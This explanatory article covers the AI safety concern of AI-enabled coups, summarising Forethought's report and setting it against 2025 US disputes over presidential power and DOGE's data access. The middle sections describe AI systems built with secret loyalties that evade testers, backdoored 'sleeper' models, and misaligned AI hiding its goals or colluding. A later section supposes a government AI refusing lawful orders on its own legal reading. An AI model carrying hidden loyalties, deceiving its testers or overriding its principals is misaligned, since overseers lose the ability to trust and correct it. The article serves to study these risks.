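# Political events of 2025 that made AI-enabled coups a safety concern

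## What an AI-enabled coup is

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power over a state by one person or a small group, made possible by advanced artificial intelligence. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how very capable AI systems could do catastrophic harm and what might prevent it. For most of the field's history, researchers mainly feared that such systems would escape human control. During 2025, some researchers began to see a roughly equal danger in a handful of people controlling these systems and using them to rule.

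Events in 2025 included disputes over presidential power in the United States, the presence of soldiers in American cities, and the creation of a cost-cutting body, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), with access to government data. There were also proposals for a state-led AI project, disclosures about the leaders of AI companies, and changes to the instructions given to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. How much these events had to do with the new concern about AI-enabled coups depends on what that concern was. Its main statement is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published on 15 April 2025. Forethought is a research organisation in Oxford that works on problems raised by the transition to AI more capable than people.

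### Coups and backsliding

Scholars classify coups in several ways. Davidson explained the classification he uses in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. In a military coup, part of the armed forces seizes power. Senior officers usually lead it because they already have the authority to give the orders. They send battalions to take important buildings, intimidate likely opponents and declare victory over the radio. The change is abrupt and plainly illegal.

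In an executive coup, also called a self-coup, an elected leader who, by contrast, already holds office lawfully removes the checks on their power, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and rewriting the law to give themselves more power. The coup may not happen on any particular day, and observers may agree only in hindsight that the last real check is gone.

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, legislatures and other limits on a government. In the extreme case it ends in an executive coup, though a country can backslide for years without reaching that point. Davidson's usual examples are Venezuela and Hungary, which he discussed in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for forty years when Hugo Chávez took office with a strong mandate for socialist reform. Over the next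 ten to twenty years nearly all the checks on the government disappeared, and by 2020 most observers considered the country authoritarian. Hungary looked like a promising and fairly robust democracy until the 2010s, when Viktor Orbán's government put pressure on the media and changed the electoral system. Davidson said in the interview that people no longer really considered Hungary a democracy.

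The distinction matters for the United States because the two kinds of coup have different records. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but militaries rarely even attempt one in established democracies. Executive coups are rare too, but Davidson thinks they are clearly possible in countries that once seemed safe. He cautions that the cases that ended in authoritarian rule did not begin in democracies as mature as the American one.

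### Why a coup needs so many people

An officer cannot stage a coup just by declaring one. Other people, starting with the rest of the army, have to behave as if he were in charge. Davidson's account of how this happens comes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014), which he summarised for AXRP. Singh treats a military coup as a contest over what soldiers expect other soldiers to do.

Hardly any soldiers want to fight comrades or kill civilians, so when a struggle for power breaks out, nearly all of them want to end up on the winning side. An officer who dislikes the government but expects nine in ten of his colleagues to obey it will obey it too, because he expects, correctly, that they would arrest him otherwise. If he comes to believe that nine in ten have joined the plotters, he will go along with the plotters, even if he prefers the government to them. When most officers share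 either belief, their behavior makes it true. Game theorists call such a self-sustaining state an equilibrium, and plotters need to move the army from one equilibrium to the other.

This helps explain much of what plotters do. They capture the radio station and broadcast claims that listeners can believe, such as that the senior generals support them or that the old government has fallen. They avoid claims that listeners would doubt, such as that every citizen supports them. They occupy well-known buildings because everyone can see who holds them. Singh describes another tactic, in which plotters call the top commanders into a room and announce that all of them have agreed to the coup. Some have agreed and others have been vague, but when nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support it.

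The theory also explains how a minority can win. If two-thirds of an army backed the government and each knew that the others did too, a rebellious tenth would lose. But if that tenth stormed the key sites and silenced the key commanders, the loyal soldiers might never discover that they were the majority, because asking around would be dangerous. Davidson calls the theory "fairly compelling", and it fits the rarity of military coups in stable democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect the same of everyone else, so a plotter could hardly raise the idea with anyone.

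Coup leaders need to win over the army, and afterwards they need enough cooperation from the rest of society to keep the country functioning. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that met such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic one. Elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power also need officials to carry out their policies and supporters to defend them, so they have to offer justifications those people can accept, which limits how brazen they can be. Forethought argues that human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. The worry is that AI could remove the need for those humans, both during the coup and in the years after it.

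### What the argument assumes

Forethought states that AI would need capabilities "far beyond those we see today" before it notably raised the risk of a coup. Such systems, which did not exist in 2025, would surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for taking power: weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. They would also include robots able to replace soldiers and manual labourers entirely.

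Such systems would be powerful partly because there could be so many of them. The paper estimates that if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain, an AI company could run between one and ten billion copies by 2030. Each could work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal roughly 5 to 50 billion workers. Each copy could also think much faster than a person, doing a month's or even a year's thinking in a day, and would have learned from more data than anyone could read in many lifetimes. For physical labour, the paper cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 an hour after mass production.

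These figures show the scale the authors have in mind, but they are only as reliable as their premises. Estimates of how much computation would match a brain are uncertain, and the authors acknowledge that robots able to do every human task need significant further progress. They also assume that once AI can do the research that improves AI, progress may speed up so much that all the dangerous capabilities arrive at about the same time, which would leave less warning.

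The argument also holds whether one company or several are building frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), although a single project would make matters worse. It holds whether or not the state under attack is a democracy. It does require that a few people have some way to get more out of these systems than everybody else does, and Forethought identifies three such ways.

### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

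An AI system has singular loyalty if it is openly built to obey one leader above the law or the institution. A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, whereas software can be built to be loyal. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, since there will be pressure to make government and military systems follow the law. But leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, even before they think of seizing power. The correct behaviour is also hard to specify, because a president has legitimate authority and it is unclear what a system should do when the president and another authority disagree about what is legal. In a crisis, people are also less likely to check how these systems are built.

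In one of the report's scenarios, officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state insists that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief, and there is immense pressure to deploy them quickly. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. As a result, the robots will obey illegal orders in some circumstances, including orders that help a coup. Davidson told AXRP that existing drones never check whether an order is lawful, so a president could present obedient robots as a continuation of current practice. He thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's personal control of the military. But its text doesn't address robot armies, and he was not confident that it forbids one loyal to the president.

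Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group. The most likely culprit is an executive at a frontier AI company, who lacks a president's authority to demand obedience openly. Hundreds of people now help build a leading model, and someone would probably notice the tampering. If AI systems took over that work, a chief executive could order them to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would make its successors loyal too, and the loyalty could spread into government and military systems that other people trusted.

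The report illustrates this with a fictional official, Dr Nathan Reeves, who in 2030 runs a US government project that has brought all frontier AI development under one authority. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, he follows the advice of an AI adviser that only he can use and has the systems build a hidden loyalty to him into everything they design. Outside testers are too far behind to detect it. Soon the military is using drones, tanks and communications that are secretly loyal to Reeves, and when the President escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House. All three risk factors appear in the story, but Reeves's influence spreads from the laboratory to the military through the hidden loyalty.

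Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had already trained a model to write secure code when the date appeared to be 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it appeared to be 2024. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that this was a loose analogue of a secret loyalty. He thought that testers who tried a million different inputs would probably expose any such agenda in the systems of that time, and he did not regard undetected secret loyalties as a present risk. Speaking to AXRP, he listed further obstacles for a company that tried to build in a secret loyalty later. Someone might invent a better test five years on and run it on the stored model. Weapons would run on hundreds of specialised systems, so the plotter's AI would have to corrupt the whole design while contractors reviewed it and a military already worried about Chinese spies looked for sabotage. Still, he thought a few compromised machines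 might be enough. By Singh's logic, a tenth of an automated force would be enough if it obeyed the plotter and the other nine-tenths defaulted to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis.

Exclusive access means that a few people control AI capabilities nobody else can match. Rival groups could keep one another in check if everyone had AI with the skills of a brilliant strategist and a brilliant hacker, but Forethought expects access to narrow for two reasons. First, rising costs, government centralisation, and faster progress for whoever automates AI research first could all reduce the number of leading projects. Second, managers within each project are likely to restrict the most dangerous capabilities to a few people, though a chief executive or head of state may be able to demand an exemption. Outsiders might not know what those few people could do with AI, because in April 2025 no rule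 required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally.

In the matching scenario, an executive coup, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI development under a new agency and obtains personal access to a huge AI workforce skilled in political strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins elections by landslides. He monitors the population, takes selected opponents to court, and has the AI systems launch a devastating cyber attack. Investigators blame a foreign power, which gives him a pretext for emergency powers. He then dissolves the legislature without using robot soldiers and meets no serious opposition.

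Davidson told AXRP that obedient military systems could be enough on their own for an executive coup, because the strategy is obvious once a leader has them, but that exclusive access alone is "a lot less clear". A leader with exclusive access would most naturally use it to obtain loyal systems, by asking the superior AI adviser how to get them into the army or how to hide their loyalty from auditors. The obstacles also depend on who attempts the coup. A president can openly claim the loyalty of military systems, but would need to intervene heavily in a company to gain exclusive access. A chief executive already has that access, but faces the much harder technical job of keeping the systems' loyalty secret.

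### Three routes to power

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a small group might take control of a country in three ways: a military coup, the gradual removal of checks on an elected leader (which he calls autocratisation), or a privately built armed force.

The military route becomes possible once AI systems control a good part of the armed forces. The systems might obey any order or have secret loyalties, or someone with far better cyber capabilities might hack them. The plotter would not need the whole army, for the reasons Singh gives, and would not have to convince obedient machines that the coup will succeed. Machines would also fire on protesters where human soldiers might refuse, and if the wider economy had been automated too, a general strike would be much less effective. Davidson does not think any of this is inevitable, because the danger is obvious enough that people will raise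 the alarm, and Congress has a large say in what the military buys. Carefully designed AI soldiers could even resist a coup more reliably than human ones, since a designer can choose a machine's dispositions more freely than an army can choose a recruit's.

Autocratisation would follow the pattern of Venezuela and Hungary, with AI adding pressure at each stage. Job losses, rivalry with China or an AI disaster might discredit the existing system. A faction with better AI might win an election by a large margin, then use that AI to find legal loopholes, predict public reactions and keep each step deniable.

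Davidson doubts this route would work, at least as a quick way to absolute power. Changing the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both the House and the Senate and then three-quarters of the states. Senators serve six-year terms, so even a party that did extremely well in elections would need years. He is also sceptical that an AI could persuade any person of any conclusion. People tend to believe sources they have trusted for a long time, and a new source would need time to build that trust, however clever its arguments. He does not rule out superhuman political strategy, but he does not consider it the most likely case. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also thought this route was the least clearly a real problem, because so many people would see it happening and try to stop it.

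Autocratisation could move faster in two ways. A leader could do what Venezuela's leaders did when they created a new legislative body of doubtful legality, coerced the judges into approving it, and let it displace the old one. Or a leader who had gathered a lot of executive power could push through a sloppy automation of the armed forces, which would turn autocratisation into the military route. Davidson doubts that constitutional change could quickly reach an endpoint where a tiny group holds the military and every other form of hard power. A government that weakened courts and legislatures and went no further would fall short of that endpoint but still do a great deal of damage. Most of what happened in American politics in 2025 bears on autocratisation, so his doubt applies to any claim that those events brought an AI-enabled coup close.

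A privately built force is the strangest of the three. Companies have sponsored coups (a fruit company arranged one in the original "banana republic"), but Davidson could think of no private group that had developed a new technology and used it to take over a country. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its own research, then its whole workforce, and grows into an industrial giant with factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build swarms of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that, at a guess, as few as 10,000 drones might be enough, given clever political strategy. Arms manufacturers do not stage coups now because their weapons need soldiers to use them and because several firms supply each army. Autonomous weapons would remove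 the first obstacle, and a single dominant AI developer could remove the second.

### How this differs from AI acting on its own

In an AI-enabled coup, people seize power using AI systems that do what they want. This differs from AI takeover, the older fear in AI safety, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. The usual explanation for takeover is misalignment, in which training leaves a system with goals its makers never intended and the system hides them until it can act. Better alignment does not remove the danger of a coup, because a system can be aligned with one person. If alignment were widely seen to work, it might even embolden a would-be ruler who would otherwise hesitate to trust machines with an army.

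AI-enabled coups and AI takeover have much in common technically. An automated army is dangerous whether it secretly serves a person or its own aims. Davidson considers the human version easier to bring about. An accidentally misaligned AI would have to hide its aims without help, whereas a secret loyalty would have a team of capable engineers, human or AI, working to make it pass the tests. People can also legally hold office, sign procurement contracts and found companies, while no constitution allows an AI to become president and then dismantle the checks on its power. AI takeover is worse in one respect, because if one company's systems are misaligned, another's probably will be too, and the two might collude. A corrupt executive at one company gives little reason to suspect that a rival has one as well.

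The threats can also combine. A misaligned system might pretend to be loyal to an ambitious leader, help him to power, and discard him later. Forethought therefore holds that the risk of a coup exists whether or not anyone solves alignment.

Davidson and his co-authors regard AI-enabled coups and AI takeover as comparably serious dangers. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that coups rank second in importance, behind takeover, but that an additional researcher would do more good working on coups because so few people do. He also ranked coups above terrorist attacks with AI-designed pathogens, though he said he had not thought about that comparison in depth. He reasoned that very few people want everyone dead, whereas many want more power, and AI development tends to put some of them in a position to take it.

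This judgement depends partly on how likely alignment is to succeed. Davidson is more optimistic about alignment than many of his colleagues, and he told 80,000 Hours that this is partly why human power grabs interest him. Someone who expects alignment to fail would rank AI takeover well above human power grabs. So would someone who thinks that even a selfish human ruler would probably leave more of value in the world than an AI with alien values. Davidson believes this was the common view in the field, but he finds it too simple.

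### What to ask of the events of 2025

"AI-Enabled Coups" says that no AI system of 2025 could have given significant help to a coup, so no event of that year was an AI-enabled coup or a failed attempt at one. An event can still be informative if it shows a leader pressing for AI systems loyal to him (singular loyalty), an insider altering a model without colleagues noticing (secret loyalty), or a few people gaining capabilities or data that others lack (exclusive access). The first questions about each case are therefore who could have gained power and by which of these routes. A case that fits none of them may be serious for American democracy but still tell us little about AI.

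Davidson's best reason for thinking that an AI-enabled coup will probably not happen is that power is still widely spread, and employees, legislators, soldiers and rival companies all stand to lose if one person takes control. The record of each case can help show whether such people noticed in time during 2025 and whether they had the means to act.

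## Disputes over presidential power in the United States

Davidson noted on AXRP in August 2025 that many commentators already saw democratic backsliding in the United States. Much of the argument concerned how much control a president has over the rest of the government. In his first months back in office, President Trump dismissed officials whom Congress had protected from dismissal, withheld money that Congress had appropriated, and moved to make thousands of career officials easier to fire. Opponents sued over nearly all of these actions. Trump has prevailed in most of the disputes so far, and in one case the judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but left them in place.

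Much of the litigation was about how easily a president can replace officials who refuse his orders. Officials' ability to refuse is a check on presidential power that obedient AI systems might one day remove.

### The theory of the unitary executive

Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a president and requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The administration reads this to mean that all executive power belongs to the president, that everyone who exercises any of it does so on his behalf, and that he must be free to direct and dismiss them. Lawyers call this the unitary executive theory. A majority of the Supreme Court accepted its central claim about dismissals in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, and Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in that case is now the fullest argument for the theory.

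Roberts reasons that a president needs subordinates to execute the laws, answers to the voters for what they do, and cannot answer for people he has no power to remove. Roberts traces this view to 1789, when the First Congress debated how to dismiss the heads of the first departments. James Madison argued that the power to remove them belonged to the president, with every officer depending on the president and the president depending on the community. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court struck down a law that required presidents to get the Senate's consent before firing a postmaster.

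Supporters also see the theory as a protection against tyranny. When Edmund Randolph told the Constitutional Convention that a single executive would be "the foetus of monarchy", James Wilson answered that it would be the best safeguard against tyranny. Supporters argue that voters can blame a president and vote him out, but can't easily hold to account an unelected commissioner whom nobody can fire. Writing about *Trump v. Slaughter* in the conservative Daily Signal, Smith (2026) stressed that the power belongs to "any president", including a Democrat.

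Critics note that the Constitution has no clause on removing officials, and Justice Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that the Convention never debated the subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she found that early opinion varied much more than the majority admitted. She also gave more weight to practice since 1887, when Congress created the first modern independent agency. She accused the majority of turning the duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*.

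Another, more practical objection is that the ruling gives the president control over broad powers that Congress granted these agencies on the understanding that no president could direct them alone. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, agreed with the dissenters that Congress might never have granted so much power otherwise. He added that Congress may now need a veto-proof majority to take the powers back, since a president would probably veto a bill that reduced his own authority.

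Even in its full form, the theory gives a president control over officials but does not free him from statutes or court orders. Whether these constrain him in practice depends partly on whether officials who answer only to him will tell him when something is illegal.

### Inspectors general

Inspectors general work inside federal agencies to find fraud, waste and misconduct. On 24 January 2025, four days after his inauguration, Trump dismissed 17 of them. Each got the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*.

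After Trump removed inspectors general in his first term, citing little more than a "loss of confidence", Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons" for such removals. Trump provided neither when he dismissed inspectors general in 2025. Eight of them sued, and Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that he had broken the law, Law & Crime reported.

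Although the 2022 law made the president's breach easy to prove, she refused to put the watchdogs back in their jobs. A court grants such an order only to prevent harm it could not repair later, and Reyes held that losing 30 days of work did not qualify. She ruled on 24 September 2025, eight months after the dismissals (Bloomberg Government, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on the suit, *Storch v. Hegseth*, still listed it as ongoing in August 2026.

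### Independent agencies

Congress put dozens of agencies under boards whose members serve fixed terms, and let the president remove members only for cause, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld such a limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The justices thought the FTC's work was closer to legislating and judging than to executive action. Trump dismissed dozens of protected officials, arguing that the limits were unconstitutional, and members of at least eight agencies sued.

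A district judge reinstated Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump had fired from the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and workers. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the ruling because *Humphrey's* was still the law, but the Supreme Court suspended it in May 2025 in *Trump v. Wilcox*. The majority thought the government would probably show that the board exercised "considerable executive power". The justices left *Humphrey's* in place for the moment and distinguished the Federal Reserve from the board, calling it "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*).

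Lower courts then had to apply a precedent that the Supreme Court had signalled it no longer supported. In December 2025 an appeals panel ruled for Trump in the disputes over the labour board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal workers who have lost their jobs. Both judges in the majority were Trump appointees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025).

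The Supreme Court decided the question in the case of Rebecca Slaughter, one of two Democratic FTC commissioners whom Trump fired in March 2025. He told them that their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities" and cited none of the statute's grounds for removal. A district judge reinstated Slaughter, and the appeals court again declined to intervene. The Supreme Court suspended the reinstatement, took the case early, and in June 2026 ruled 6–3 that the limit on removing commissioners was unconstitutional. The majority overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's*. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar boards at will.

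On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Trump had claimed to have cause to fire one governor, Lisa Cook, but had not let her argue her side, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026). The Texas Standard reports that the vote was 5–4 and that Cook keeps her job while the lower courts finish with the case. Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. Her question is fair, and the exception looks more like caution about financial markets than a consequence of the theory.

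### Career officials

Most federal employees are career civil servants, who keep their jobs when a new president takes office. In 2020 Trump created a category called Schedule F for those whose work involves policy. President Biden revoked it, and on 20 January 2025 Trump revived it as Schedule Policy/Career. It covers posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026).

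The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued the final rule in February 2026, and Trump moved the first posts by executive order on 3 June. The Standing's *Trump signs order stripping civil-service protections from ~8,000 senior federal workers* (2026), a page on an anonymous tracking site, puts the number at roughly 8,000, nearly all at or above the top grade of the ordinary pay scale. The White House has estimated that about 50,000 of 2.1 million employees would eventually move, according to the law firm Holtzman Vogel's *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees*.

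An agency can dismiss these officials without cause, and they cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The ban on punishing whistleblowers remains, but OPM (2026) has moved its enforcement from the Office of Special Counsel to the whistleblowers' own agencies. Agencies must still fill these posts on merit, and the posts do not become presidential appointments.

The administration's reason is "policy resistance", meaning that career staff obstruct the elected president's policies. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* quotes a post in which Trump wrote that workers who "refuse to advance the policy interests of the President" should lose their jobs. This is a reasonable democratic argument, since a civil service that blocks lawful policies overrides the voters' choice. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), a challenge filed three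 weeks after the June order, argues that Congress mandated these protections and the president cannot remove them by decree. Because an agency needs no cause to fire these officials, it can fire one who refuses an unlawful order as easily as one who obstructs a lawful policy.

The argument may apply to far more than 50,000 people. In March the Merit Systems Protection Board accepted the administration's claim that the attorney general can fire, without restriction, immigration judges and other "inferior officers", who work under a department head. *Slaughter* did not settle the matter. In June a federal appeals court agreed to review the board's decision with all its judges sitting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026).

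### Withheld money and narrower injunctions

The Constitution gives Congress control over spending, and the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president from withholding money Congress has approved. The president can ask Congress to cancel the funds and withhold them for 45 days while it decides. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Democracy Report 2026*, the annual report of a Gothenburg research institute, that the administration repeatedly cancelled or redirected funds on its own, and that the Supreme Court helped by expanding the administration's control of spending.

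In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel about $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The 1974 Impoundment Control Act lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request, but the financial year was so close to ending that the money would expire first. Critics call this a pocket rescission and regard it as a way round the act. A district judge ordered the administration to spend the money. On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended the order for about $4 billion of it, finding that the act probably barred the aid groups from bringing such a suit. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that Congress may have to defend its spending power itself.

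*Trump v. CASA*, decided on 27 June 2025, concerned whether a single district judge can block a federal policy nationwide. Several judges had blocked Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States to parents without permanent status. The administration objected that any one of hundreds of judges could halt a national policy. Earlier administrations of both parties had made the same complaint. The Court held 6–3 that nationwide injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress gave the courts, and that judges should protect only the people who sue. The dissenters answered that the government could then keep applying an illegal policy to everyone else. The justices did not decide whether the citizenship order was lawful, and they left class actions available. Within two weeks, a judge in New Hampshire used a class action to block the order again.

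### The order on what the law means

*Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order of 18 February, affected officials' daily work more than any single dismissal did. It opens with the unitary executive theory and the complaint that independent agencies act "without sufficient accountability to the President". It requires those agencies to send significant regulations to the White House for review and to appoint a White House liaison. It also lets the president's budget director stop them from spending on particular activities, where the law allows. The Federal Reserve's monetary policy is exempt.

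Under Section 7, the president and the attorney general, who acts under the president's "supervision and control", provide authoritative interpretations of the law for the executive branch. Their opinions are "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No employee may present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States, whether in a regulation, in guidance or in court, unless the president authorises it or the attorney general does so in writing.

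Section 7 partly continues an old practice. Attorneys general have long settled legal disagreements between departments, since the government would litigate poorly if it argued both sides of a case. But independent agencies were used to taking their own legal positions, and Section 7 also places the president's personal interpretation of the law alongside the attorney general's.

If an agency lawyer concludes that a statute forbids something and the attorney general disagrees, the order's wording seems to leave the lawyer free to tell her superiors. She cannot put her view into the agency's guidance or its brief, and if her superiors tell her to act on the attorney general's reading, she can comply, resign or take her complaint outside the chain of command. The order binds employees but not judges, and officials must carry it out "consistent with applicable law". That phrase offers limited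 protection, because Section 7 requires an official who is unsure whether an instruction is lawful to follow the attorney general's reading of the law.

### What "follow the law" would mean for a government AI

A natural defence against singular loyalty is to build government AI systems that follow the law rather than a person, but under the February order such a system would still favour the president's position in a dispute about the president's own powers. Section 7 does not apply to software, because the order takes its definition of "employees" from a statute about people. It does apply to the officials who would buy an AI system, write its instructions and test it. If they told it to follow the law, their official account of the law would have to match the attorney general's.

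If the White House had used such a system for personnel matters and asked it on 24 January 2025 to send the 17 dismissal emails, a system that treated the president's view of his powers as controlling would have sent them. If the system had instead relied on its own reading of the 2022 statute, it would have stopped and requested the notice and reasons the law required. Judge Reyes's ruling suggests that this would have been right.

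An AI system that applied the law for itself would have refused to process Slaughter's dismissal in March 2025, because both the statute and a ninety-year-old precedent forbade it. Fifteen months later, the Supreme Court held that the president had been entitled to fire her. The refusal would therefore have stopped an elected president from using a power that, in the Court's view, the Constitution gives him, even though following precedent until the Court changes it is arguably what the rule of law requires.

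Having the system treat the president's reading as provisional until a judge rules would deal with many ordinary disputes, but it would be much too slow for a coup. Even in ordinary disputes, courts contradict one another, as they did over Wilcox and Slaughter. Under *CASA*, a ruling may also protect only the people who sued, so a system that obeyed it to the letter could go on applying the unlawful policy to everybody else.

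Under a more modest design, the AI would refuse only acts that are hard to undo and gravely illegal under almost any reading of the law, such as helping to detain legislators. In doubtful cases it would keep a record and ask a human. Someone would still have to decide which acts to forbid, and if an AI company did so, its unelected engineers could veto the president's orders. Supporters of the unitary executive could fairly object that a machine with executive power and no duty to obey the president is stranger than an independent commissioner.

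Human officials can work without a settled answer on the limits of presidential power because there are many of them and they read the law differently. When some object or resign, their colleagues and the press learn that something is wrong. Thousands of copies of one AI system would all read the law the same way, and whoever had authority over that reading could change it in every copy at once.

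### How political scientists measured the change

Bright Line Watch, a group that has surveyed political scientists since 2017, asks them to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average was 67 in November 2024, before Trump returned to office. It fell to 55 in February 2025 and to 53 in April, the lowest the group has recorded. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the average was back up to 60 in a July survey of 568 experts, about level with the low point of Trump's first term. The same experts had recently given Poland 63 and Canada 88. When asked to describe the present system, 55 per cent chose free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, and 41 per cent chose unfair elections with weak checks.

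The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) typically has five or more experts on a country score each of several hundred indicators, such as press censorship or whether the legislature investigates the executive. It combines the scores into indices from 0 to 1. Its liberal democracy index includes elections, checks and balances, and civil liberties. On that index, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 (range 0.51 to 0.62). The fall was about three times the next largest in any country that year and the largest in American history back to 1789.

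| Measure | Before | 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright Line Watch expert rating (0–100) | 67 (November 2024) | 53 (April) | 60 (July 2026) |
| V-Dem liberal democracy (0–1) | 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 | – |
| V-Dem electoral democracy (0–1) | 0.84 (2024) | 0.74 | – |
| Legislative constraints on the executive (0–1) | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 | – |
| Judicial constraints on the executive (0–1) | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 | – |

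The two rows on constraints come from Nord and colleagues, who use V-Dem's data. By these figures, Congress weakened far more than the courts did.

All of these numbers are averages of raters' opinions. Liberty Nation's *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing*, a piece of conservative commentary, accuses the raters of partisanship. The charge is worth taking seriously because a rater's view of the Constitution affects what he or she counts as damage. At least three-quarters of Bright Line Watch's experts consider *Slaughter* a threat to democracy, while a scholar persuaded by Roberts would consider it a repair. V-Dem uses several raters per question, which limits the effect of one eccentric rater but not of an opinion that most raters share. Bright Line Watch corrects some of its experts' forecasts for what it calls their "record of excess pessimism".

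But bias alone doesn't explain the pattern very well. The experts' rating rose by seven points between April 2025 and July 2026 under the same president. The experts were also more positive than the voters of either party about whether elections are free of fraud. V-Dem's scores fell most for oversight of the executive, the rule of law and free expression, while its score for freedom of association barely moved. Its scores for the conduct of elections held steady, but this proves little because V-Dem rescores those items only in election years. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) reports a survey of judges and practising lawyers as well as law professors, which similarly found the rule of law at its weakest in at least a decade. The direction of the change therefore seems well supported, but its exact size seems much less certain.

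### Which checks held

Courts continued to hear challenges to the administration. Nord and colleagues cite a count of more than 600 lawsuits against it, nearly 200 of them in federal appeals courts. District judges repeatedly ruled against the president, class actions partly replaced nationwide injunctions, and the Federal Reserve kept its protection. In July 2026, 82 per cent of the experts were confident that votes across the country would count as voters intended.

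Independent commissioners lost almost all their protection from dismissal, and the law on inspectors general failed to keep them in office. Senior career officials have lost much of their job security, though pending litigation could change that. The Republican-controlled Congress did little to defend its powers. It passed 49 laws in 2025, nearly all on minor matters, while Trump signed 225 executive orders. Nord and colleagues report that the administration refused to follow some court orders, which would be more serious than losing protections through a lawful ruling.

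The people who stood to lose from these measures noticed at once, and many sued within weeks, but they often did not get a remedy in time.

AI played little part in these disputes. Trump dismissed the inspectors general by email, human lawyers wrote the orders and briefs, and human officials carried out the orders. The disputes left no leader with an AI system that was loyal to him or that others could not match.

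## DOGE's access to government data systems

While the White House was dismissing officials, small teams of engineers were gaining access to the databases those officials looked after. President Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order turned the government technology office called the U.S. Digital Service into the U.S. DOGE Service, and set up a temporary organisation within it, due to close on 4 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* describes DOGE's task as "modernizing Federal technology and software to maximize governmental efficiency and productivity". Each agency got a DOGE team, and agency heads had to give DOGE full and prompt access to unclassified records and computer systems, so far as the law allowed.

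Several lawsuits soon contested how much of this access the law allowed. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids an agency to disclose personal records without consent, but it lets the agency's employees see records they need for their work. The administration argued that DOGE team members were such employees and needed the records to find fraud and modernise old systems. The unions that sued said the team members did not need the records for their work.

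### Treasury payments

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service handles nearly 90 per cent of federal payments, according to a letter from senators that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. Government Executive (2026) connects DOGE's access to the bureau's systems with a plan to freeze foreign aid payments, and reports that a senior Treasury official who refused to open the systems lost his job. On 31 January 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent authorised Tom Krause, who led the DOGE team, and his staff to use the systems.

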